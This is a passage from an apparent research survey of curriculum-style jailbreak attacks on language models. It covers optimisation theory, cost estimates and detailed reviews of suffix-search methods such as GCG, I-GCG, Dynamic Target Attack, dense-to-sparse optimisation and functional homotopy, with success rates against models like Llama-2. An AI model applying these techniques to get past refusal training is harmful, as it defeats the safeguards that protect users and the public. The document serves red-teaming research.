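Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which a chain of easier problems is certain to lead to the right answer. Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, study a version of the continuation method that makes a function easier by blurring it. The blurred value at a point is the average of the function over a ball of radius $\delta$ around it:

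$$\hat f_\delta(x)=\mathbb{E}_u\big[f(x+\delta u)\big],$$

where $u$ is a random point in a ball of radius 1. A large radius smooths away small bumps and valleys. The method minimises a heavily blurred version, halves the radius and continues from the point that it has reached.

The guarantee covers functions that meet two conditions at every radius:

- The minimum of the blurred function lies within $\delta/2$ of a minimum of the next, less blurred one.
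- Within a distance of $3\delta$ from its minimum, the blurred function is strongly convex. In other words, it is shaped like a bowl whose curvature is at least some fixed amount $\sigma$.

Hazan and colleagues call such functions σ-nice. In their proof, the search at each radius $\delta$ continues until it is within $\delta/4$ of the current minimum. The next minimum is at most $\delta/2$ from the current one, so the next stage starts within $3\delta/4$ of it. That stage uses half the radius, and its bowl extends $3\delta/2$ from the new minimum, so the starting point lies inside it. The search can then run downhill to the new minimum, and the process repeats until it reaches the original function.

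Under these conditions, the method gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value, with high probability, in roughly $1/(\sigma^2\varepsilon^2)$ gradient steps. If the search can use only function values, not gradients, it needs about $d^2/(\sigma^2\varepsilon^4)$ steps, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Halving the error then takes sixteen times as many steps, compared with four times as many when gradients are available.

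Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation*, make weaker assumptions and get a weaker result. They blur the function with a bell-shaped weighting and prove an upper bound on the value that the method finally reaches:

$$f(\hat x)\le w_1 f^\dagger+w_2\sqrt{\alpha}.$$

Here $\hat x$ is the final solution, $f^\dagger$ is the minimum of the simplified function, and $\alpha$ measures how rapidly the original function varies, with sharp wiggles making it larger. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ don't depend on the function. The bound limits how bad the final solution can be but doesn't guarantee that it is the best one. It assumes that a continuous path of solutions leads from the easy problem to the original. Mobahi and Fisher point out that such a path need not exist in general, and that there may be more than one. Hazan and colleagues object that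 the analysis assumes one can blur the function and minimise the result, without giving an efficient way to do either. They add that the function fixes the precision guaranteed, so more work can't improve it.

Neither guarantee extends to jailbreaking. A search over discrete tokens has no convex basins to descend. An attacker model's weights are continuous, so training one is closer to what the theory describes, but nobody has shown that the success rate is even approximately σ-nice as a function of those weights. This seems unlikely when the target refuses everything, because the reward is then zero over a wide region, and a flat region has no curvature. Weakening a target also differs from averaging over nearby attacks, so the theorems would need new proofs even if the conditions held.

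The theory is more useful as a list of things to check. The condition on neighbouring minima rules out jumps like the one in the two-valley example, and the condition on curvature ensures that each starting point has a slope to follow. Both conditions apply to a particular sequence of problems, and an attacker has many to choose from. *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion* (2016) notes that any difficult function has infinitely many possible easy versions and infinitely many routes from each, and that the quality of the final solution depends critically on the choice. One curriculum's failure is therefore weak evidence against curricula in general, and its success may depend heavily on the designer's choices.

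### What the chain costs

Suppose direct search succeeds on one attempt in a million. The first success then takes a million attempts on average, and an attacker limited to 100,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

Suppose that a curriculum has five stages, including the last one against the original target, and that the attacker starts each with a success probability of 0.02. The first success in each stage takes 50 attempts on average, or 250 for all five. The attacker must also train at each stage to be ready for the next. If that takes 100 groups of 64 attempts, it adds 6,400 attempts per stage and 32,000 in total, far more than the 250 needed to find the first successes.

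The saving depends on carry-over at every stage. The table shows what happens if one of the five goes wrong, with the same allowance for training:

| Scenario | Attempts needed for first successes | Total with training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search and training | 1,000,000 | 1,006,400 |
| All five stages start at 0.02 | 250 | 32,250 |
| One stage starts at 0.0001 | 10,200 | 42,200 |
| One stage starts at 0.000001 | 1,000,200 | 1,032,200 |

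A stage that is 200 times harder than planned adds less than a third to the total. If carry-over fails completely, the attacker faces one stage with the same chance of success it would have had against the original from the start. The curriculum then takes slightly more work than direct search, and adding easy stages elsewhere would not help.

The example leaves out several things. An attacker who wants just one working prompt can stop at the first success and needs no training, which favours direct search. An attacker who wants a reusable model needs many successes, because one success in a million attempts will hardly change what the model does next. The figure for direct training is therefore probably too low. Attempts may also differ in cost, and those against a small model on the attacker's own hardware can be much cheaper than those against a commercial one. But the attacker must also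 pay to make a weakened copy and to try sequences that are later abandoned.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, give the comparison a general form. If $N(b \mid a)$ is the number of samples needed to get from skill level $a$ to skill level $b$, a curriculum with $L$ stages is cheaper when

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} N(\ell \mid \ell-1) < N(L \mid 0).$$

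Suppose that direct training needs $C^L$ samples and that each of the $L$ stages of a well-spaced curriculum needs only $C$. The curriculum then needs $LC$ samples in total, which grows linearly with the number of stages rather than exponentially. If direct training needs one million samples and there are five stages, $C$ is about 16 and the whole curriculum takes about 80 samples. If the stages are uneven, the hardest one dominates the total. A stage that needs $C^3$ samples would take about 4,000, and the other four together only about 63.

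Savings on this scale come from being able to check a partial solution before finding the rest. A six-digit combination lock has a million settings, but someone who could test the first digit alone, then the first two, and so on, would need at most 60 tries. Bu and colleagues prove that the exponential saving holds for reasoning problems with this structure, in which the model must make a series of correct choices and each easier task is the opening part of the full solution. Their proof requires the untrained model to give roughly equal probability to the options at each step. *h1* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for problems that chain several skills together. Direct training needs batches that grow exponentially with the length of the chain, while the samples needed with a curriculum grow only polynomially, as long as the training signal for each skill does not fade too quickly as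 the model masters it.

Early stages can also take less work because their standards are lower. The analysis in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) assumes that each task is simpler than the next by a constant factor, and that earlier tasks can tolerate larger errors. An attacker can often satisfy the second assumption.

It is much less clear that a jailbreak resembles a combination lock. Some attacks may have parts that an attacker can discover separately, such as a setting that makes the request look legitimate and a format that discourages refusal. Others may work only as a complete prompt, so half of the prompt would have no effect on any version of the target. These proofs show how large the saving can be when a problem has the right structure, but experiments on real targets are needed to find out how often jailbreaks have it.

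### Whether the order matters

The main objection to curricula comes from ordinary supervised learning. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers on four datasets to test whether showing easy examples first makes a difference. They scored each picture's difficulty by how often networks classified it correctly when it was not in their training data. Training then began with a small pool of pictures that grew to include the whole set.

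Wu and colleagues compared three orders for adding pictures to the pool: easiest first, hardest first and random. The random order is the important control because its pool grows in the same way as the other two, so any advantage that easy-first training has over it must come from the order. They tried 180 schedules for each order, varying the pool's initial size and the speed and shape of its growth, and ran each schedule three times.

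On the two main datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, no order did significantly better than ordinary training, and the three orders did about equally well. On CIFAR-10, a random order had the best average accuracy. The result was the same on FOOD101, a larger set of food pictures.

Many of the 540 curricula, each combining an order and a schedule, beat the average of ordinary training because, with so many, some were bound to do well by chance. Wu and colleagues therefore also made 540 ordinary runs, divided them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group as a baseline. Against that baseline, the curricula had no advantage. Anyone who tries many sequences of intermediate targets and compares the best with a single direct run likewise risks mistaking chance for a benefit.

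Easy-first training did help when training time was short or the data was bad. The full runs lasted 35,200 steps, or 100 passes through the data. With 1,760 steps, easy-first training beat ordinary training, and with 352 steps, a single pass, its lead was larger. Random order also beat ordinary training at 352 steps, so part of that gain came from the small starting pool. When Wu and colleagues scrambled between 20 and 80% of the labels, easy-first training won by a wide margin. At two of the four noise levels, however, the best schedules never included the mislabelled pictures, so this benefit came more from leaving out bad examples than from ordering good ones.

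Later work on language models is mixed:

- *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separates the choice of data from its order. It took the data that three curricula had used up to the point where the model performed best, shuffled it and trained again. The shuffled data did better than a random sample of everything, and the ordered data did better still. All three curricula were ones in which performance had peaked early and then fallen, which may not be typical.
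- *mR3* (2025), on models that grade other models' answers, compares random, easy-first and hard-first orders, among others, and reports that easy-first was best on one validation set.
- *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested small models and found no general gain. One ordering improved accuracy on a particular kind of question by about 9 percentage points on average but did nothing for the largest model, and another reduced accuracy on a different grammatical test by about 14 points.

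*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) may explain such results. In its mathematical model, a curriculum speeds up learning but has very little effect on final performance, and in some settings easy-first and hard-first orders both help. A curriculum would then help little in a long training run and more in a short one, as Wu and colleagues found.

None of this evidence comes from problems where direct training gets no feedback. If a network calls a cat a dog, the label shows which answer should have been more likely, so training can adjust the weights however hard the picture is. A refused jailbreak shows only that the prompt did not work. Wu and colleagues also changed only the order of a fixed set of examples, whereas a curriculum attack changes the problem itself, and they warn against generalising to kinds of training unlike their own. The graph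 puzzle is a better guide, and in that experiment the easier examples made the difference between complete failure and success.

The objection is stronger where direct training occasionally succeeds. An attacker that already wins 5% of its attempts gets an informative group 96% of the time, which makes its position more like that of an image classifier. One could then reasonably expect a curriculum only to speed up progress. It would not let the attacker reach anything that longer direct training could not. Faster progress may still be useful, since attackers usually have a limited query budget.

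Part of the finding may carry over even to targets that give no feedback at first. The easier versions might be essential even if their order hardly matters. In the five-stage example, an attacker could divide its attempts evenly among all five targets from the start. At any time, only about a fifth of them would go to the target it was ready for, so it would need up to five times as many attempts as the curriculum, or about 161,000 with training. That is still less than a sixth of the attempts needed for direct search. On these figures, most of the saving comes from having the easier targets, and putting them in order reduces the number of attempts by up to another factor of five.

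Comparing a curriculum attack only with direct optimisation can't separate the effect of training on intermediate targets from the effect of their order. Reversing the order doesn't help much either, because the attacker then starts with the original target, where it gets no feedback and will almost certainly do badly whether or not the order of the easier stages matters. A better control would train on the same targets, mixed together or with the intermediate ones in random order, using the same total number of attempts.

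## Varying the request, the required output or the constraints

Some curricula leave the target model unchanged and make another part of the problem easier. The attacker can start with a milder request, require less of the reply, or relax the rules on what a prompt may contain. Most of this work concerns suffix search and dates from 2024, when Llama-2-7B-Chat was the usual hard target. The reported success rates are out of date, but several of the experiments are still useful because they separate the effect of a warm start from that of the rest of the method.

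The table compares six methods with the four conditions for a curriculum attack.

| Method | What starts out easier | Ordered sequence | Rising difficulty | Warm start | Original objective last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | The request | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Self-transfer | The request | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Re-suffix | Nothing, clearly | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Same model, but a new target text |
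| Staged suffix search | The output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dynamic Target Attack | The output | Yes, but chosen along the way | Not measured | Yes | Yes |
| Dense-to-sparse optimisation | The constraints | Yes | Yes, with occasional steps back | Yes | Yes |

### Easier requests first

GCG usually starts each search from a row of filler characters. In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) noticed that the starting suffix affects how quickly the loss falls, and that some requests are much harder than others. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, GCG made faster progress on fraud than on pornography. They found a suffix for one fraud request and started the search on every other request from there. Their variant of GCG, I-GCG, combines this easy-to-hard initialisation with a more explicit target opening and an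 update rule that can replace several tokens in one round.

Jia and colleagues tested each change separately against Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

| Version | Success rate | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG | 54% | 510 |
| New target opening only | 82% | 955 |
| Multi-token updates only | 72% | 418 |
| Warm start only | 68% | 64 |
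| All three | 100% | 55 |

The warm start raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, which is seven requests out of 50 and could be partly chance. The average number of rounds fell much more sharply, but this overstates the saving because the averages seem to cover only successful searches. With the warm start alone, 32% of searches failed. If those had run to a limit of at least 955 rounds and been counted, they would have pushed the average above 300 by themselves. If failed searches ran for 1,000 rounds, for example, the average over all requests would be about 735 rounds for ordinary GCG and 364 with the warm start. The warm start would then halve the work, whereas the published averages suggest an eightfold saving.

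The source of the starting suffix also complicates the comparison. Jia and colleagues describe generating it with the full I-GCG method, so some of the warm start's apparent benefit may come from the other two changes. Finding that suffix also takes computation, although an attacker with 50 requests has to do it only once.

At about the same time, Andriushchenko and colleagues developed the same idea for random token search and called it self-transfer. Each search could restart up to ten times, though one run was usually enough. The next table shows the success rate on 50 requests after they added each part of the attack.

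| Target | Prompt template alone | With random search | With self-transfer as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2-7B | 8% | Not given | 12% |

On Llama-2-7B, self-transfer raised the share of requests solved from half to all. On the newer Llama-3-8B, random search already solved every request, so self-transfer only made the search faster. The paper also reports success rates of 96% and 100% for the full attack on two GPT-4 models, but no separate figures for self-transfer on those models.

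R2D2's developers trained it specifically to resist GCG suffixes, and self-transfer barely helped against it. A different kind of prompt, which included examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted, succeeded on 90% of requests with no search and on 100% with random search. Starting with a milder request did little because R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts with suffixes, so the attacker needed to change the form of the prompt rather than the request.

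Some of the benefit of self-transfer may come from starting with a suffix that already works on many requests, rather than from making the search easier. The universal suffix that Zou and colleagues found for Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on most new requests without further search, and Andriushchenko and colleagues note that a suffix found for one request often transfers to others. Counting how many requests the starting suffix works on before any further search would measure this effect.

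Liu, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Transferability for Large Language Models*, added a second stage called re-suffix after noticing that the loss can keep falling without the output becoming more harmful. They first search for a suffix that works and keep the harmful reply it produces. In the second stage, they start from that suffix and search for others, using the harmful reply as the target instead of the stock opening. The new target may well be easier than the old one, since the model has already produced it once, so the method has a warm start but no clear rise in difficulty.

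Re-suffix alone had little effect. On 50 requests from a competition run by AI Singapore, it raised GCG's success rate from 46% to 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 24% to 30% on Vicuna-7B, while the average number of steps rose from 540 to 780. A fixed prompt template, tested separately, raised the success rates to 80% and 86%, respectively.

A simpler warm start did better. In another track of the competition, the organisers' limits on computing restricted each search to 100 rounds of 32 candidates. When Liu, Zhou and Yan started from suffixes they had found in the earlier track, the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 66 to 91%. The earlier searches had allowed up to 1,000 rounds of 128 candidates, or 40 times as many evaluations. A warm start can therefore improve the results of a very short search, but in this case the earlier searches had already done much of the computation.

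### Easier outputs first

GCG asks the model to begin with a whole sentence, and that sentence can be split into stages. Liu and colleagues, who had found that the first token of the opening was the hard one, built a two-stage search around it. The first stage ignores the rest of the sentence and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_1(s)=-\log p(y^*_1\mid x,s),$$

where $y^*_1$ is a general word of agreement that suits any request. The second stage starts from the resulting suffix and minimises $\mathcal{L}(s)$, the usual GCG loss for the full opening. Both stages aim for a universal suffix, so the search adds up the losses for several requests.

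The first stage is no harder than the full objective, even though it consists of the hardest token. The full loss is the first-token loss plus other terms that are never negative, so $\mathcal{L}(s)\geq\mathcal{L}_1(s)$, and any suffix that brings the full loss below a threshold also brings the first-token loss below it. Concentrating on one token also removes the competition from the others.

After 100 steps of the staged search against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the loss on the first token was close to zero. Under ordinary GCG it was still above 10, meaning the model gave that token a probability of less than one in 22,000. Few staged attacks had succeeded by then, since a single word of agreement doesn't do much to determine the rest of the response. Success rates rose in the second stage and peaked within about another 100 steps.

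Liu and colleagues trained their suffixes on 41 requests from HarmBench, another standard collection, and tested them on 159 others. Both methods had 500 steps in total, so the first stage used part of the staged search's budget.

| Target | Ordinary GCG | Staged search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 69.4% | 81.1% |
| Starling-LM | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 84.4% | 84.3% |

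The gain was largest on Llama-2, where GCG did worst, and absent on Mistral, where it did best. This pattern is consistent with staging helping mainly when direct search gets poor feedback, although GCG also had less room to improve on Mistral, where it already succeeded 84% of the time. The comparison is one of the better tests of a curriculum against direct optimisation because both methods use the same target, number of steps and basic search.

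### Targets that move

The stock opening may be a poor target even when an attacker approaches it in stages, because there may be many other compliant replies that the model is more likely to give. *Dynamic Target Attack* (Xiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes the target from the model's own replies and replaces it repeatedly during the search.

Each cycle has two parts. The program first samples 30 replies to the request with the current suffix attached, using settings that make the replies more varied than usual. A judge scores them for harmfulness, and the program keeps the highest-scoring reply $r^*$. It then adjusts the suffix for ten steps to make the first $L=20$ tokens of that reply more likely, mainly by minimising

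$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(r^*_j\mid x,s,r^*_{<j}).$$

The next cycle samples new replies with the improved suffix. After every step, the program also tests an ordinary reply and stops if the judge scores it as harmful enough. The default is 20 cycles, or 200 steps.

An example in the paper shows why this might help. At the start, a sampled reply had a log-probability of −36.7, compared with −52.6 for a reply that used the stock opening, which made the sampled reply about eight million times more likely. A few steps of optimisation raised the sampled reply's log-probability to −28.0, while thousands of steps raised that of the stock reply only to −39.1.

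A sequence of changing targets is a curriculum only if the targets become harder. The method works through a sequence of targets, keeps its suffix from one to the next, and ends with the original request to the original model, but it is less clear whether the targets become harder. The program chooses each target from replies that are fairly likely under the current suffix, so each should be within reach of that suffix. A later target counts as harder only if it would be more difficult to reach than an earlier one in a search from scratch. This is plausible if later replies are more harmful, but Xiu and colleagues don't measure it.

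Their main experiment on this point kept the total at about 200 steps and varied how often the program chose a new target. It used 100 AdvBench requests on Llama-3-8B.

| Cycles | Steps per cycle | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 34% |
| 2 | 100 | 41% |
| 5 | 40 | 70% |
| 10 | 20 | 85% |
| 20 | 10 | 92% |
| 40 | 5 | 95% |
| 200 | 1 | 100% |

With one cycle, the target comes from the model's own replies but never changes. The low success rate suggests that a natural target isn't enough when the attacker has to choose it before the suffix has had any effect. More cycles also mean more samples, from 30 with one cycle to 6,000 with 200, so the improvement could come from having more replies to choose from. A second experiment makes this unlikely, because the method still succeeded on 90% of requests with only one sample per cycle. At the default of 20 cycles, that is at most 20 samples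 spread over the search, and they worked far better than 30 samples taken at the start.

But the same result raises a doubt about whether the attack works by moving towards increasingly harmful targets. With one sample per cycle, the judge has nothing to choose from, so the target will sometimes be a refusal. Xiu and colleagues argue that the first targets needn't be very harmful, because each cycle can shift the model's replies a little further from refusal. Another possibility is that changing the target keeps the suffix varied, so that the 200 test replies amount to 200 fairly different attempts. The attack would then succeed more because of repeated attempts than because of a curriculum. The scores of successive targets would help to settle this, as would a new search that used the last target of a successful run from the start.

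Comparisons with other methods suggest that choosing better targets and changing them during the search both help. COLD-Attack adjusts its suffix much as Dynamic Target Attack does, but aims for a fixed opening. It succeeded on 42.4% of HarmBench requests, averaged over five models and judged by GPT-4, compared with 82.4% for Dynamic Target Attack. AdvPrefix, which uses several carefully selected openings but doesn't change them during the search, succeeded on 63.8%. Roughly half the gap between COLD-Attack and Dynamic Target Attack may therefore come from choosing better fixed targets. This estimate is uncertain because the methods differ in other ways and were allowed different numbers of rounds: 2,000 for COLD-Attack, 1,000 for AdvPrefix and 200 for Dynamic Target Attack.

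### Looser constraints first

The search for a suffix is slow because the suffix must consist of real tokens. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an attacker with white-box access can instead feed in a weighted mixture of embeddings that corresponds to no single token. Mixtures vary continuously, so the attacker can follow the gradient instead of testing one swap after another. At the end, however, the attacker must replace each mixture with the token that has the most weight in it. If the weight was spread over many tokens, this changes the input a great deal and the loss rises sharply.

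Hu, Yu and colleagues, in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, a paper from 2024, tighten the constraint gradually. At each position in the suffix, a mixture may give weight to at most $S$ tokens, where

$$S=\exp(\text{number of tokens in the target opening that the model gets wrong}).$$

If the model gets 11 or more tokens wrong, $S$ is larger than Llama-2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and there is no real limit. With five wrong, each mixture can contain up to about 148 tokens. With none wrong, $S$ is 1 and every position must hold a single real token. When $S$ is not a whole number, the program gives some positions a higher limit than others. One error makes $S$ about 2.72, for example, so in a 20-token suffix, 14 positions may mix three tokens and the other six may mix two. (In one passage, Hu and colleagues use the loss in place of the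 number of errors, which would make the tightening smoother.)

This is close to a classical homotopy method. Any suffix that satisfies a tight limit also satisfies a looser one, so lowering $S$ makes the problem harder, and $S=1$ is the original problem. Each time $S$ changes, the search continues from its current mixtures. But $S$ depends on the number of errors, so the limit loosens again if a step adds errors.

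Hu and colleagues ran 16 searches in parallel for up to 5,000 steps each, which took 93% as much computation as standard GCG. They succeeded on 96.2% of 520 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 53.8% for GCG. The average time per request fell from 20.6 to 11.1 minutes. On Vicuna and Zephyr, two easier targets, GCG succeeded on at least 98% of requests, so the benefit was mainly speed.

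The gain over GCG reflects the combined effect of the schedule and a different optimiser. To isolate the schedule's effect, Hu and colleagues kept their own optimiser and held $S$ constant.

| Limit on tokens per position | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

A constant limit of 1 is close to direct optimisation, because the final constraint applies from the start. The rise from 29.0 to 96.2% on Llama-2 is therefore good evidence that the looser stages help. A constant limit of 3 probably failed on that model because the mixtures never came close enough to real tokens, so the schedule also has to tighten the limit by the end.

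The schedule's success also depended on the optimiser. Hu and colleagues used one with momentum, so each step continues partly in the direction of earlier steps. The method succeeded on 96.2% of requests to Llama-2 with the usual high momentum, but on only 4.0% with the same schedule and no momentum. Momentum can carry a search through small dips and over low ridges, so this result fits the theoretical concern that an attacker who follows a solution in small steps may get stuck.

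A second version of the method adds a warm start. It runs eight relaxed searches instead of 16 and, if none succeeds, uses the best result as the starting suffix for 100 rounds of GCG, a fifth of the usual number. This took 67% as much computation as standard GCG. Its advantage was clearest on a stricter task, in which the model had to produce one of 574 specified strings exactly. Against Llama-2, GCG alone succeeded on 41.3% of strings, the relaxed search alone on 32.6%, and the combination on 75.4%. The relaxed search evidently found good starting points for GCG even when it did not succeed itself.

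Dense-to-sparse optimisation also made some progress against R2D2, the model trained specifically to resist suffix attacks. Hu and colleagues report a 26.5% success rate on HarmBench, where GCG scored zero. Attacks that rewrite the whole prompt in natural language did better, with the best reaching 76.5%. Loosening the constraint on tokens can improve a suffix search, but the result is still a suffix rather than a rewritten prompt.

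An attacker can also leave out a defence at first and then put it back. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, tried this on a harmless task in which the model had to avoid the word "purple". They had trained a Vicuna model to do this, and GCG had found a suffix that defeated the training. When they added a second defence, a short conversation in which the model declines four similar questions, the suffix failed every time. They then restarted the search from that suffix with the conversation in place and found one that made the model say "purple" in 93.3% of cases. A successful search can thus start from a suffix that never works, although the paper gives no result for a search from scratch, which might also have worked.

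### Results on newer models

Xiu and colleagues reran several of these attacks on models released in 2024. The next table shows success rates on 100 HarmBench requests, again judged by GPT-4.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 37% | 40% | 17% |
| I-GCG | 73% | 48% | 19% |
| Prompt template and random search | 68% | 70% | 69% |
| Dynamic Target Attack | 85% | 75% | 88% |

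I-GCG's large advantage over GCG on Llama-3 almost disappears on Gemma. Xiu and colleagues suggest that I-GCG's long fixed opening is a very unlikely reply for some models. The starting suffix may also have been less useful on Gemma. Andriushchenko and colleagues' random-search attack was more consistent, but much of its strength comes from its prompt template. These figures compare complete attacks with different budgets, so they can't show how much each attack's curriculum contributed.

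The choice of judge adds to the uncertainty. For I-GCG against Llama-3, the success rate was 17% according to one automated judge, 73% according to GPT-4 and 96% according to a third. Disagreement this large can even change the ranking of the methods.

Xiu and colleagues also attacked two larger models without using their gradients. They sampled the moving targets from each larger model but adjusted the suffix on Llama-3-8B. Moving the target helped only on Llama-3-70B, where the attack succeeded on 85% of requests, compared with 59% for AdvPrefix, which uses fixed openings. On Kimi-K2, a large open-weight model from 2025, the rates were 70% and 72%, respectively.

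None of the published tests covered here tried any of the six methods on a frontier model from 2026. Suffix search may no longer suit such models, because it needs gradients or log-probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Liu and colleagues also point out that a defender can detect these suffixes fairly easily because they look so unlike ordinary text.

### Warm start or order

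All six methods start the search on a later objective from an earlier solution. The benefit might come only from a good starting point, in which case any working suffix would do. Or the benefit might depend on the earlier problem being easier.

The easiness of a request may not matter in itself. If any suffix that works on a hard request also works on easier ones, a suffix from a hard request would be the better starting point because it is closer to what the attacker needs. The attacker would then start with an easy request only because they can solve it. Against Llama-2-7B, random search solves half the requests without help, so the attacker has many working suffixes to choose from, and the one from the easiest request may not be the best.

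The main experiments on I-GCG and self-transfer don't compare starting suffixes from easy requests with those from hard ones. In the competition, Liu, Zhou and Yan raised the success rate by 26 percentage points by reusing old suffixes, and they don't describe choosing those suffixes by difficulty. This suggests that reusing suffixes may help even when they aren't chosen from easier requests.

An experiment on suffix length goes further by moving mostly from a harder problem to easier ones. On Llama-2, GCG did slightly worse from scratch with 40 tokens than with 20, but much better with 60 or more. On OpenChat-3.5, it did worse at every length above 20 tokens. Liu and colleagues took a 20-token suffix for Llama-2, repeated it to make longer ones, and continued the search for another 500 steps. The figures are success rates on the 159 test requests.

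| Suffix length | GCG from scratch | From the repeated short suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17.0% | 32.1% |
| 60 | 34.0% | 45.3% |
| 80 | 34.6% | 54.7% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 51.6% |

The warm start did better than searching from scratch at every length, including 60 tokens and above, where the earlier problem was the harder one. But it had used 1,000 steps in total, compared with 500 for the searches from scratch, so the extra steps may explain part of its advantage.

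Some starting points still work better than others. Liu and colleagues also prepared suffixes on three other models, some with ordinary GCG and others with only the first-token stage, and used them to start searches against Llama-2. Both methods ran for the same number of steps.

| Source model | Start from ordinary GCG | Start from the first-token stage |
|---|---|---|
| Starling-LM | 12.6% | 29.6% |
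| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 28.9% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 23.3% | 25.2% |

A search from scratch succeeded on 19.5% of the test requests. Searches that started from an ordinary GCG suffix succeeded on 19.9% on average, and those that started from a first-token suffix succeeded on 27.9%. The simpler objective produced a better starting point, probably because a suffix optimized only for agreement is less closely fitted to one model and one set of sentences. Much of the average difference comes from Starling, and the result might not hold if both stages used the same model.

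The strict order of the stages seems to matter less. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of the staged search that alternated between up to 20 steps on the first token and up to 30 on the full opening. With 20-token suffixes and the same 500 steps, it succeeded on 37.7% of test requests to Llama-2, compared with 39.0% when the first-token stage was finished before moving on and 19.5% for ordinary GCG. These results suggest that spending some time on the simpler objective helps, and that the attacker can return to it later with little loss in success rate.

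With constraints, however, the order is built into the problem, because a search that began with real tokens and ended with mixtures would not produce a usable prompt. An experiment could still compare gradual tightening with a schedule that tightened and loosened at random before finishing at a limit of 1.

Directly testing whether rising difficulty helps across requests would take fairly little compute. A researcher could rank the requests that ordinary search solves by how many rounds each one took, then start searches on the unsolved requests with suffixes from the easy, middle and hard groups. Every group would need the same total budget, including the rounds spent finding its starting suffixes. If the hard group did best per round, easy requests would be useful only for getting a first working suffix with little compute. If the easy group did best, rising difficulty would have some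 value beyond the warm start.

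## Varying the target model during prompt search

Wang and colleagues' functional homotopy method changes the target model during the suffix search, whereas searches that start with an easier request, output or constraint keep the model fixed. The attacker makes a series of copies of the target that refuse less and less, finds a suffix that works on the copy that refuses least, and then goes back through the series to the original, adjusting the suffix along the way.

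### Searching over parameters and prompts

An ordinary prompt search treats the model as fixed. If $p$ stands for the model's parameters and $x$ for the prompt, the search minimises a loss $f_p(x)$ by changing $x$ alone. Wang and colleagues write the same loss as a function of both:

$$F(p,x)=f_p(x).$$

Prompts consist of discrete tokens, but parameters are real numbers, so gradient descent works well on them. The attacker therefore starts by keeping the prompt fixed at some $\bar{x}$, usually the request followed by filler characters, and training the model to lower the loss. Each update produces a new set of parameters, which the attacker saves as a checkpoint. The series $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_K$ runs from the original model to one for which

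$$F(p_K,\bar{x})\leq a,$$

where $a$ is the loss at which a prompt counts as good enough. By that point the model should comply without any help from the suffix.

The attacker then goes back through the checkpoints from $p_{K-1}$ to $p_0$. At each one, the search starts from the last suffix it found, tries random replacement tokens at one position at a time, and keeps the best. Ideally it moves on once the loss is below $a$. The suffix it finds for $p_0$ is the finished attack.

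The method relies on neighbouring checkpoints being vulnerable to similar suffixes. But any one suffix will eventually stop working, and a few token swaps may not repair it.

Wang and colleagues took two shortcuts in their experiments. They trained one series of checkpoints on all their test requests together, instead of one series per request, and they skipped most of the checkpoints. The search jumps from the 500th checkpoint to the 250th and, if it succeeds there, to the 125th. If it fails at the 250th, it discards the new suffix and tries the 375th, which is easier. When every jump succeeds, the attacker reaches the original model in nine jumps instead of 500. The first jump skips too many updates for the argument about neighbouring models to apply directly, but the search can try smaller jumps when a larger one fails.

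To make a weakened copy, Wang and colleagues trained a model to begin its responses with the standard affirmative opening, but it often produced the opening and little else, which the judge rejected. Training on 8,000 examples from an older red-teaming dataset reduced this problem, but the checkpoints closest to the original were then consistently harder to attack.

### What the hardness theorem covers

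Wang and colleagues motivate their method partly with a proof that finding a good prompt is NP-hard if one assumes nothing about the model's structure. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in a large class called NP, and no known method solves all the problems in that class quickly.

The proof turns one of these puzzles, 3-SAT, into a neural network. The puzzle consists of $k$ clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find values for the variables that satisfy every clause. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0. For clause $i$, it adds up the values of the three parts and caps the total at 1, which gives a score $c_i$. Its output is

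$$f(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i.$$

The example clause scores 0 if A is false, B is true and C is false, and 1 otherwise. The output therefore falls to $-k$ only when the input satisfies all the clauses. Any method that could always tell whether such an input exists would also solve the puzzle. A network with a single hidden layer can do this calculation, and a language model of unrestricted design could contain such a network.

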